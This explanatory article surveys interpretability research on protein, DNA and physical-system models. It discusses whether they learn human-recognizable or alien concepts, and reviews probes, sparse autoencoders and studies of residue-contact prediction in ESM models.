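# Human-recognizable concepts found inside models trained on protein, genomic and physical data

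## The worry about alien concepts, and the models and methods that test it

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Most of it concerns large language models, which learn from text that people wrote. A smaller body of work examines networks that learn from scientific data: the amino-acid sequences of proteins, the DNA of whole genomes, atmospheric records, fluid simulations and videos of simple mechanical systems. These data contain no explanations of biology or physics, yet researchers often find structure inside the networks that matches something scientists had already named, such as the pairs of amino acids that touch in a folded protein, the boundaries of a gene's coding regions, or a tropical cyclone.

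The findings bear on whether humans will be able to understand a machine's concepts, a question people also ask about far more general AI systems.

### The worry in short

A learner forms its concepts from its data. People form theirs from what they see, hear and touch, and from languages that serve their needs. A protein model receives only strings over a twenty-letter alphabet. It need not sort those strings the way a biologist would, so its concepts may have no human counterpart. In that case, someone inspecting the network would find numbers that drive its predictions but be unable to say what they represent.

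*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons to expect that advanced AI will. First, the world can be divided into concepts in many ways, and human needs and human brains determined which one people use. Second, other concepts may work better for a particular task, such as a difficult scientific prediction. Third, the true structure of the world may be far from ordinary human thinking, in which case a better model of the world will contain stranger concepts. The author does not expect alien concepts everywhere, since the features humans use to recognize perceptible things like dogs and chairs may be about the best available. Alien concepts are more likely in theoretical domains, where humans keep replacing their own concepts. The basic vocabulary of physics has changed far more since ancient Greece than the concept of a dog has.

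Proteins, genomes and pressure fields fall on the theoretical side of that line, where the essay's author thinks alien concepts are likely. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about instruments such as the electronic nose, which records a chemical as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time. A network trained on these recordings may learn stable, useful distinctions for which people have no perceptual category.

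Human science also includes concepts of things nobody perceives, though. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists fields, wavefunctions, genes and quarks among the unobservable entities that scientists use in their theories. People reached those concepts through instruments and inference. Data that humans can't sense can therefore still lead to a concept that humans hold, and only examining the inside of actual networks can show how often this happens.

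### Familiar, learnable and alien concepts

A *familiar* concept is one that human science already has a name for. The alpha helix, a coiled shape common in proteins, is familiar because biochemistry textbooks define it.

A *learnable* concept is one that humans lack but could acquire through explanation or study. The clearest example comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for directions that represented plans. They kept those that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped a second AI agent choose its moves. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept. In one position, most players would capture a pawn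 or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found more of them in new positions than they had before. Four people is a small sample, and chess is a human invention, but the result shows that humans can learn a concept that came from non-human experience.

An *alien* concept is one that humans could not learn, even with help. An example, which here has to be imaginary, would be a signal inside a protein model that switches on at scattered positions in unrelated proteins. Removing the signal would reliably make the model's predictions worse. Yet biologists who had studied thousands of cases and heard every explanation anyone could devise would still be unable to predict where it would appear next. Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that such representations may exist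 in language models, also use hypothetical examples.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts the same distinctions in terms of sets. Let C_M be the machine's concepts and C_H the human ones. Familiar concepts are in both sets. Of the concepts that are only in C_M, people could learn some with effort or good translation, and the rest are alien. In practice these two kinds are hard to tell apart, because a researcher who fails to interpret a concept learns that it is unfamiliar but little about whether a better explanation would have worked.

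Image recognition provides a real example of this uncertainty. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network misclassify it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) recounts that some of the features behind these errors reliably predict the right category on ordinary new images, although humans do not use them. Whether humans could in principle understand these features is an open question.

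When a study of a scientific model reports "recognizable" or "interpretable" concepts, it nearly always means familiar ones. Researchers usually compare the network's internals with a list that people drew up beforehand. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) scored features extracted from a protein model against 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a human-curated protein database, and those annotations label fewer than a fifth of the features. According to MIT News, in *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, a team at MIT used a language model to make the comparison, but it still relied on the known function, family and cellular location of each protein.

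Networks could organize information in an enormous number of ways, but interpretability researchers keep finding concepts they already had words for. Pierucci and colleagues call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist's question about why nobody has met extraterrestrials. They explain that the researchers' tools mostly detect familiar concepts, so the published findings are a biased sample of what networks contain. That seems right to me, at least for the unlabelled part of a network.

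Claims about familiar concepts are better supported. A match with a known label, if it passes the checks described below, is evidence that the network contains that concept, whatever else it contains.

### What the models learn from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so biologists write it as a string of letters. A *residue* is one amino acid at one position in the chain. When the chain folds, residues far apart in the string can end up side by side, forming a *residue contact*. *Secondary structure* means the local folding patterns, mainly the alpha helix and the beta strand, which is a stretched-out section that lines up beside other strands. A *motif* is a short recurring pattern with a known function, in protein or DNA. For example, the protein sequence asparagine, almost any residue, then serine or threonine marks a place where a cell may attach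 a sugar. Biologists write DNA in an alphabet of four letters. Many genes in animals and plants alternate between *exons* and *introns*. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, cuts out the introns and joins the exons together.

Researchers train a protein language model by hiding some letters of a real sequence. The network assigns a probability to each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position. The penalty at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct letter. A uniform guess gives a penalty of ln 20, or about 3.0, while a probability of one half on the correct letter gives about 0.7. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to lower the average penalty. ESM-2, the model that Simon and Zou studied, learned this way, without any structural annotations. Its successor ESMC trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according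 to Biohub (2026), the research organization that released it.

Protein sequences carry indirect evidence of shape. When a mutation changes one of two residues that touch in the folded protein, a matching change in the other can restore the fit, so the two positions tend to vary together across related species. This pattern, called *coevolution*, allows a network trained only on sequences to infer three-dimensional structure without learning the physics of folding.

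Genome language models learn from DNA in much the same way. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in sequences from 128,000 genomes, according to CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026). Nobody marked the genes in its training text. AlphaGenome 2, by contrast, which Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, trains on laboratory measurements of what cells do with their DNA. Finding a concept of gene regulation inside that model would be less surprising, because its training targets already reflect gene regulation.

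For physical data, the usual model is an *emulator*, a network that takes the present state of a system and predicts the next one. A weather emulator takes a grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities and predicts the same grid some hours later. A fluid emulator does this for simulated flows, and a video model predicts the next frames of a scene such as a swinging pendulum. The weather emulator is given no labels for where cyclones are, but people chose the quantities on its grid. Because temperature and pressure are human concepts already present in the input, only what the network builds from them can count as a discovery. Raw video is a stricter test because pixels do not give the network angles and speeds directly.

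General-purpose chatbots make poor test cases even when they handle proteins well. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Anthropic's latest models predict the next amino acid in little-studied bacterial proteins. But these models were also trained on human writing about biology, so a concept of the alpha helix inside them could come from that writing.

### Probes and interventions

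A *representation* is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input or part of one. The smallest version of ESM-2 has six layers, and each layer produces 320 numbers for every residue. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a stricter standard for saying that such numbers represent a property. The numbers must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and a researcher must be able to make the network err in a predictable way by inserting the information where it does not belong.

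A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's representations, to test whether they contain information about that property. To look for helices, researchers collect residues whose structure is known from experiments, and fit a weight vector w and a constant c so that w·x + c is high when x represents a helix residue and low otherwise. They then test the probe on proteins it has not seen. The network itself stays unchanged. Researchers usually keep the probe simple, because a powerful one could work out the property by itself from raw clues in the representation. Even a simple probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and it can find only properties that someone has labeled.

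An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in a representation. Researchers change the representation, let the rest of the network run, and observe the output. They may add a multiple of some direction to x, or replace part of x with a reference value. Pierucci and colleagues warn that zero is not always the right reference, since it need not mean that the concept is absent. They also recommend comparing the intervention with random changes of the same kind, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, and an intervention is informative only if its effect is specific.

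### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) makes it possible to search without choosing a concept beforehand. It is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction for the input. Each direction, together with its strength, is a *feature*. Simon and Zou used 10,240 features for representations of 320 numbers. With so many directions there are endless ways to make the sum come out right, so the training has to prefer some of them. The standard choice is to minimize

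‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes total activation, which drives most strengths to zero. A larger λ buys sparser sums at the price of worse reconstructions. Other designs impose a hard limit: the SAE for Evo 2 has 32,768 features and lets at most 64 be active at once, as CAIRN Institute reports.

After training, researchers look up the inputs on which a feature is strongest and try to work out what they have in common. To intervene on a feature, Simon and Zou fix its strength at a chosen value, recompute the sum, add back the SAE's error x − x̂, and pass the result to the next layer. Adding back the error means that any change in the output comes from the altered feature and not from the SAE's inaccuracy.

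Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because of a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The case for this hypothesis has weakened somewhat. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues from image and language models that researchers misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Neither result covers protein or DNA models, so researchers need to compare neurons with SAE features separately in those models.

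A more pressing problem is that an SAE may identify a model's concepts poorly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, and it is most likely to miss rare concepts. The method also assumes that concepts are sparse and correspond to single directions, so it could miss a concept with some other form, whether familiar or alien.

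### The random-weights control

A feature may match a known label because of what the network learned in training, or because of the input data and the network's architecture. To tell these explanations apart, a *random-weights control* repeats the analysis on an untrained or scrambled copy of the network. Simon and Zou, for example, shuffled the values within each set of weights in ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model.

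Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed why this step matters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on trained language models and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The random copies' features tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, which is easy to describe and requires no learning. The protein equivalent would be a feature for the amino acid leucine, because even a network with random weights gives leucine its own pattern of numbers. Secondary structure is a harder test, because the same amino acid can sit in a helix in one protein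 and in a strand in another.

### Scoring a match

Researchers use three scores to measure how well a feature matches a label. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fall on labelled residues. *Recall* is the share of labelled residues on which the feature is active. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a set of proteins has 100 residues labelled "zinc finger", a small fold that holds a zinc ion. A feature is active on 50 residues, 40 of which have the label. Precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and recall is 40/100 = 0.4. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. This is below their ordinary average of 0.6 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value.

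An F1 score can depend as much on the unit of counting as on the feature. If those 100 residues form four zinc fingers and the feature is active somewhere in each, recall per finger is 4/4 = 1 and F1 rises to about 0.89. Simon and Zou count recall per domain, meaning per labelled region, because a feature that picks out two key positions in a region of several hundred residues would otherwise score close to zero. Their F1 scores are therefore not comparable with standard ones. Selection can also inflate scores. Testing thousands of features against hundreds of labels will produce some good matches by luck, so the chosen pairs need a second test on proteins that weren't used to choose them.

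### What alien concepts would look like

A probe for a familiar concept might succeed even if a protein or weather model relied largely on alien ones. For example, information about helices could be recoverable from a protein model's activations even if the model organized them around other concepts. Intervening on the model would reveal this, because altering the direction the probe found would have little effect on the predictions, while altering some direction that matches no familiar concept would have a large effect.

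If a model had learned an alien concept, an SAE would find features that recur when researchers retrain the SAE, behave consistently on new data, and match no annotation. But features with more ordinary explanations can look the same at first. The feature may be an artefact, which a random-weights control or an intervention can expose. The database may lack a label it should have, which researchers can check using other databases or laboratory experiments. Or people may be able to learn the concept, which researchers can test much as they did with the grandmasters, by having specialists study examples and then predict where the feature will be active next. The feature would begin to suggest an alien concept only if specialists repeatedly failed this test and the feature demonstrably mattered to the network.

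In a model of a physical system, the sign of alien concepts would be a small set of internal variables that forecast as well as the physicist's variables, but every attempt to translate them into the physicist's variables fails. Agreement between separately trained networks would not rule out alien concepts because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two systems could converge on a distinction that humans lack. For each kind of evidence, the question is therefore what it would have looked like if the models had learned alien concepts, and whether the researchers could have told the difference.

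## Searching for a concept chosen in advance: residue contacts and secondary structure

The most direct way to look for a human concept in a network is to choose the concept first and then test whether the network's internals predict it. In protein models, researchers have most often tested for residue contacts. Laboratories have determined the structures of many proteins, so researchers can check predicted contacts against known ones. They can also use a method that predicted contacts from sequences before protein language models existed as a baseline.

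Most studies count two residues as in contact if they are within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They usually leave out pairs that are near neighbours along the chain, since those are close in any fold.

### Why contacts leave a trace in sequences

A *multiple sequence alignment* lists versions of one protein from different species, one per row, with corresponding positions in the same column. Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein, and four species have these letters there:

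| Species | Position 12 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|
| A | K | E |
| B | K | E |
| C | E | K |
| D | E | K |

Lysine (K) carries a positive charge and glutamate (E) a negative one. Opposite charges attract, so K-E and E-K pairs hold the fold together, while K-K and E-E pairs push it apart, and the two positions therefore coevolve.

*Mutual information* measures how much one column reveals about another:

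I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a,b) is the share of species with amino acid a at the first position and b at the second, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids that occur. K and E each make up half of each column. If the columns varied independently, each of the four combinations would appear in a quarter of the species, so every logarithm would be log₂ 1 = 0 and the mutual information would be 0. In the table, K-E and E-K each appear in half of the species, so each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, for a total of 1 bit.

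A network trained to fill in hidden letters can use this pattern to predict them better. If it assigns equal probability to K and E at position 57, its penalty there is ln 2, or about 0.7. If it also uses the letter at position 12, the penalty falls to zero. Training therefore rewards the network for linking the two positions, even without labels showing that they touch.

However, correlation alone is a poor guide to contacts. Suppose position 57 also touches position 90, which doesn't touch 12, and each touching pair has opposite charges in 90% of species. If 12 and 90 influence each other only through 57, they have the same charge in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of species. Their mutual information is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for each touching pair. A real protein contains many such chains of contacts, so ranking pairs by mutual information would give high ranks to many that don't touch.

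*Direct coupling analysis* removes the indirect links by fitting one model to all the columns together. A simple version inverts the matrix of correlations between positions. With K written as +1 and E as −1, the correlation is −0.8 for each touching pair and 0.64 for positions 12 and 90. The entry for 12 and 90 in the inverse matrix is proportional to (−0.8)(−0.8) − 0.64 = 0, while the entries for the touching pairs are not zero. A more elaborate version, the Potts model, gives a whole sequence a probability proportional to

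exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

where hᵢ holds the preferences of position i for each amino acid and Jᵢⱼ is a table of couplings between positions i and j. The larger the numbers in the table, the more likely a contact.

Shared ancestry also produces false links. If species A and B inherited K-E from one ancestor, and C and D inherited E-K from another, the pattern could have arisen just once, by chance. Researchers reduce this problem by using large, diverse alignments and applying the *average product correction*, which subtracts from each pair's score the amount expected from the average scores of its two positions.

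### Attention heads that link touching residues

Most protein language models are transformers, which pass information between positions through components called *attention heads*. For each position i, a head computes weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one over all positions j. A larger weight means position j contributes more to the next representation of position i. Each head produces a square table with one number for every pair of residues, the same format as a map of contacts.

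Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared these tables with known structures in five protein transformers. For each head, they counted how many of the pairs with a weight above 0.3 were contacts. Contacts made up 1.3% of all pairs in the data, but 63.2% of the high-attention pairs in the best head of ProtBert-BFD and between 44.5% and 58.5% in the best heads of the other four models. Pairs with stronger attention were even more likely to be contacts. Salesforce, where the team worked, reported that 76% of the attention above 0.9 in one head of the smallest model, TapeBert, fell on contacts.

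The team picked the best of 144 or more heads, so it corrected its significance tests for the number of heads. Neither an untrained network nor one trained on shuffled sequences could serve as a control, because neither produced any attention weight above the threshold and there was nothing to score. The team instead shuffled the weights of the trained models. Training clearly created the strong attention, but the study has no untrained network with equally strong attention for comparison.

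Vig and colleagues also looked at binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. These are 4.8% of positions, yet some heads in four of the five models gave them about half of their attention. At least one of these heads can be described more simply as attending to the amino acid cysteine. Head 6 in layer 11 of TapeBert gave 49% of its attention to binding sites and 64% to residues that the cell modifies chemically, but it gave 83% to cysteine, which makes up only 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often bind metals and undergo modification, so a head that only picked out cysteines could score well on both labels. Contacts are harder to explain by amino acid type, because the same two amino acids can touch in one protein and lie far apart in another.

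### A contact map from twenty proteins

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, combined the heads of one model into a contact predictor. They used ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2 with 650 million weights and 660 attention heads, and fitted a logistic regression:

p(i and j touch) = 1 / (1 + exp[ −β₀ − Σₕ βₕ Aₕ(i,j) ])

Aₕ(i,j) is the attention between residues i and j in head h, averaged over both directions and corrected for background. The fitting adjusted only the β values and left ESM-1b unchanged. A penalty pushed most β values to zero, leaving 102 heads.

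The team fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others. The regression receives only the attention values for one pair of residues at a time, without the amino acids or the rest of the protein. Twenty proteins are also far too few for it to learn how proteins fold. Almost all of its accuracy must therefore come from the attention maps.

For comparison, the team used Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to an alignment of each protein's relatives. The score was the precision of the top L predictions, where L is the number of residues in the protein. For a protein of 200 residues, the score is the share of the 200 highest-scoring pairs that are in contact. The figures below cover long-range pairs, which are at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

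| Method | Precision of top L pairs |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, with ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, with larger, optimized alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions | 39.9% |

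The last row uses no known structures. The researchers instead fitted the regression to Gremlin's strongest couplings for 20 alignments, treating them as true contacts. The result was nearly as good, which supports their view that the regression only locates contact information that ESM-1b had already learned. The one-protein result varied considerably with the choice of training protein, averaging 35.6% over 100 repetitions with a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

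ESM-1b predicted contacts slightly better than the best version of Gremlin overall, and was more accurate on only 55% of the proteins. It did better on proteins with few known relatives, presumably because it can apply patterns from one protein family to another, while Gremlin is fitted to each family separately.

Most false contacts were within a few positions of a real one. In one exception, the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the contacts counted as false joined one chain to the other. The label covered only contacts within a single chain, so it was narrower than the pattern the network had learned. Vig and colleagues suggest more generally that attention may reflect a somewhat different kind of interaction from the standard definition of a contact. The 8-ångström cutoff is a convention, and the evolutionary pressure on two residues does not stop at exactly that distance.

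### Secondary structure

Helices and strands are more local than contacts, and networks appear to represent them in earlier layers. Vig and colleagues trained linear probes on the representations from each layer of TapeBert. The probes could recover secondary structure from the lower layers, while information about binding sites and contacts built up in deeper ones. This order makes sense, since whether a short stretch of chain forms a helix depends a good deal on its own sequence, but a long-range contact depends on two distant stretches.

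Rao and colleagues found a related division among the heads of ESM-1b by fitting separate regressions for pairs of residues at different distances along the chain. One head was strongly associated with local contacts, three to five positions apart, and had a strongly negative weight for long-range ones. A helix makes one turn roughly every 3.6 residues, so contacts about four positions apart are typical of helices.

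A linear probe can combine hundreds of numbers, so its success does not mean that the network has a separate "helix" component. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compares how well individual units match biological labels. In the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2, SAE features scored 0.94 for phosphotyrosine, a tyrosine to which the cell has attached a phosphate group, but only 0.55 for helices and 0.56 for beta strands. Individual neurons did slightly better on secondary structure, at 0.64 and 0.60. Units of the paper's own generative model reached 0.64 and 0.71. Phosphotyrosine is an easy target because it always involves the same amino acid. Helices are among the most familiar concepts in biochemistry, but the network seems to spread them over many units or split them into narrower kinds.

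### Do larger models represent contacts better?

Contact precision has mostly risen with model size. In tests by Rao and colleagues, versions of the older ESM-1 with 6, 12 and 34 layers reached 13.2%, 23.7% and 34.7%. Rao and colleagues also found that contact precision rose during training as models got better at predicting hidden amino acids.

The trend continues in ESMC, the successor to ESM-2. According to Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, the version with 300 million weights performs about as well as an ESM-2 more than twice its size. The 600-million version rivals the ESM-2 with 3 billion weights, and the 6-billion version beats every ESM-2 by a wide margin, including one with 15 billion. Biohub measured performance with the same kind of regression that Rao and colleagues used. Precision rose steadily over several orders of magnitude of computing power, and small experiments predicted the larger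 models' results.

The benefit of larger models is less clear. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, tested whether high scores depend on proteins whose relatives were in the training data. Of 553 recently published structures, 56 had no close match in a large sequence database, and he used 29 of these for the final test. When he averaged ten attention heads, the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 reached 45.9% and 46.3% precision. On an older benchmark, the larger model had led by nearly three points. Precision was 30 to 36 points lower on the new proteins, though some of that drop may be because they are harder to predict.

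A test on 29 proteins is too small to be conclusive, and it provides little evidence about ESMC, whose training data are more recent. Biohub used structures published after a cutoff date for its scaling curve, but a new structure can belong to a protein whose sequence has been public for years, and about nine in ten of Thorstenson's candidates failed his filter. Some of ESMC's improvement could therefore come from storing the patterns of more protein families. Those patterns would include the coevolution from which contacts can be inferred, but not contact maps themselves, since ESMC never trained on structures.

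The training task may matter as well as size. Thorstenson also examined ProGen2, which predicts each amino acid only from those before it. The best heads in its largest version, which has about 6.4 billion weights, reached 19% on the older benchmark, against 68% for the 650-million-weight ESM-2. A concept that is easy to read in one model can therefore be hard to find in another trained on similar data. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

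### Stored statistics or the physics of folding?

A network could predict contacts without anything like a person's understanding that the chain folds in space and that forces hold parts of it together. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compared three explanations for ESM-2's success. The model might have learned the physics of folding, it might recognize a whole protein family and retrieve that family's contacts, or it might store many pairs of short sequence patterns that tend to touch and reuse them across families.

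Their evidence against the idea that ESM-2 had learned physics came from isoforms, the different proteins that a cell can make from one gene by joining its exons in different ways. Some isoforms lack a piece from the middle of a folded region and probably cannot fold properly. The team ran 18 of these through three structure predictors, including ESMFold, which is built on ESM-2. For a shortened form of the oxygen-storing protein myoglobin that lacks two helices, ESMFold predicted nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, with a deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape exposes water-avoiding residues that the missing helices would normally cover. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same mistake. No one has determined the structures of these isoforms in the laboratory, so the argument depends on how implausible the predictions are. Other research had already shown that ESM-2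 is less accurate for proteins with few relatives in its training data, which would also be surprising if it had learned physics.

The team then extracted contacts from ESM-2 without fitting anything to known structures. They replaced the residue at each position i with every possible amino acid a and recorded how much the model's score for each amino acid b changed at every other position j. The resulting table, J[i,a,j,b], is called the *categorical Jacobian*. To get one number per pair of positions, they squared the entries, summed over a and b, took the square root and applied the average product correction. The categorical Jacobian of a Potts model exactly matches its coupling tables, so the two kinds of model can be compared.

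Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top L/2 long-range pairs from this method were contacts, compared with 67% for the inverse-covariance method and 87% for a regression trained on structures. The tables from ESM-2 also resembled the couplings computed from alignments, and the resemblance increased with model size before levelling off. ESM-2 behaves as if it had stored coevolution statistics for many protein families, even though it receives only one sequence at a time.

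To test whether ESM-2 relies on whole protein families or smaller patterns, the researchers measured how much of a protein it needs to predict a contact. They picked two touching segments of 11 residues each and hid everything else, which usually made the predicted contact disappear. Then they revealed more of the protein, either next to the segments or at random positions. Neighbouring residues were about three times as effective as random ones for segments close together in the chain, and 2.5 times as effective for distant ones. If the model needed to identify the whole family, residues from anywhere should help about equally. For segments whose centres were 15 residues apart, revealing about 16 neighbours on each side restored half of the contacts.

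The contacts often returned abruptly. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side, but predicted the complete contact when 14 were visible. In 82% of the close segments that recovered, adding one residue raised the signal by more than half its full value.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs and the statistics that connect them. They also roughly estimated how much storage this would take. Couplings between every pair of positions in 20,000 families of average length 256 would need about 261 billion numbers. If each residue has only about four contacts, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much. They do not rule out that the model also recognizes complete folds, because a long run of neighbouring residues could help it do so.

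Batra and Keluskar (2026) challenge the link with coevolution in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*. They renamed the amino acids consistently, for example by turning every K into L and every L into D. In the toy alignment, this would leave the mutual information at exactly 1 bit. A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment therefore returns the same contacts, but ESM-2 kept an average of only 1.5% of its own top predictions across nine proteins. When they swapped amino acids only within chemically similar groups, ESM-2 kept 65.5%, although it still lost almost all of its top predictions for one of the proteins, protein G.

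Batra and Keluskar infer that the models rely on the identities of the amino acids and do not compute contacts from coevolution alone. For ESM-2, this is compatible with the account by Zhang and colleagues, because renaming the amino acids would make stored motif pairs learned from natural proteins useless. The Potts model also had an advantage, because the researchers refitted it to the renamed sequences while ESM-2 kept its old weights. The result for MSA Transformer is stronger evidence, because that network takes a whole alignment as input and could in principle have found the renamed patterns there, but it kept only 14.7% of its predictions.

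A protein with its lysines replaced by leucines would not fold the same way, so a model that captured chemistry would also change its predictions, and reliance on amino acid identity is not in itself a defect. The tolerance for similar amino acids suggests that the network groups them roughly as chemists do. Vig and colleagues had found a sign of this in 2020. The similarity of two amino acids in TapeBert's attention correlated at 0.73 with a standard table of how readily one replaces the other in evolution, compared with −0.02 after shuffling.

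If Zhang and colleagues are right, the network predicts contacts using a very large collection of motif pairs, so "contact" is an accurate name for what it predicts but a poor description of its mechanism. A biologist could understand any one pair, but probably could not hold the whole collection in mind.

### Tracing a contact prediction through ESM-2

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) used the abrupt jumps to look inside the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The inputs just before and after a jump are almost identical but produce very different outputs, so few internal differences can be responsible. They studied two proteins, the enzyme MetXA and TOP2, which untangles DNA. Revealing two more residues of MetXA raised its contact score from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more residues of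 TOP2 raised its score from 0.06 to 0.86.

The researchers ran the model on two versions of each protein, a "clean" one with the contact and a "corrupted" one without it, and recorded the activity of 4,096 SAE features at each of eight layers. They then estimated how much the contact score would fall if a single feature at a single position took its corrupted value during the clean run. They used these estimates to rank more than ten million combinations of feature and position.

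They then kept only the top-ranked combinations at their clean values and set the rest to their corrupted values. For MetXA, 2,401 combinations (0.022% of the total) were enough to preserve 70% of the clean score. For TOP2, 1,801 were enough.

Thousands of items are too many to inspect by hand, so the team repeated the search one layer at a time and looked up the proteins that most strongly activated each remaining feature. In the MetXA analysis, they found features for very short motifs in layer 4. One was active two positions before an isoleucine, and it switched on at position 131 only after the isoleucine at position 133 became visible. In layers 8 and 12, they found features for *domains*, which are sections of protein that fold as a unit and recur in many proteins. One of these responded to the domain that makes up MetXA.

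To test whether the motif features control the domain features, the team set a motif feature to its corrupted value and recorded the new value of a later domain feature. In another clean run, they changed only the domain feature, setting it to the recorded value, and measured the effect on the contact score. Several motif features acted on the MetXA domain feature in this way, and TOP2 showed a similar pattern. This suggests that early layers detect short motifs, later layers use them to recognize the domain, and the contact prediction depends on both.

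The labels applied fairly well to other proteins. In a sample of 10,000, the proposed motifs reappeared around the positions where the motif features were most active. The team also tested 23 matches between a feature and a domain, and 18 had an AUROC of at least 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a protein with the domain gets a higher score than one without it.

These results partly support an explanation that Zhang and colleagues had considered less likely, that the model does something close to recognizing the protein's family. Short motifs also matter, as they proposed. The two findings are compatible if a few extra neighbouring residues complete a motif and the motif is enough to identify the domain.

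Much of the mechanism remains unlabelled. Nainani and colleagues identified 23 of the 91 important combinations in the three layers examined for MetXA as motif or domain detectors. In layer 12, they identified 8 of 50. Some of the labelled features are also puzzling. In layer 8, features for domains that MetXA does not have mattered about four times as much as the one for its own domain. The researchers suggest that the model checks related folds. These features may instead respond to something the different domains share, with the label describing only where they are most active. An unfamiliar concept could be among the unlabelled features, but manually inspecting a few examples is too weak a test to show that one is there.

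The study covers two proteins, chosen because they show a jump, and eight of the model's 33 layers. The SAEs also miss part of what the model computes. In layer 8 for TOP2, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct was alone enough to keep the contact score at the required level.

### What a successful probe shows

When a simple probe predicts contacts in new proteins, the network's representations contain information about contacts in an easily read form. Rao and colleagues make a strong case for this because their regression was simple, was trained on very little data and worked on thousands of proteins.

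A probe that fails or performs poorly shows less about a model than one that succeeds. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (Rajapakse, 2026) reports that a linear probe on ESM-2 located binding sites with an AUROC of 0.885, while a system that also received a map of the protein's contacts reached 0.983. Rajapakse concludes that ESM-2's features alone do not contain the structural explanation. But the second system also used a more powerful network, which may have extracted information from ESM-2 that a linear probe could not.

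Even an excellent probe does not show whether the network uses the information it detects. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative for this reason. The categorical Jacobian goes further because it changes the input and measures how the model's amino acid predictions change. It shows that the prediction for a residue depends most strongly on the residues it touches, but not that the network first works out which residues touch and then uses the answer.

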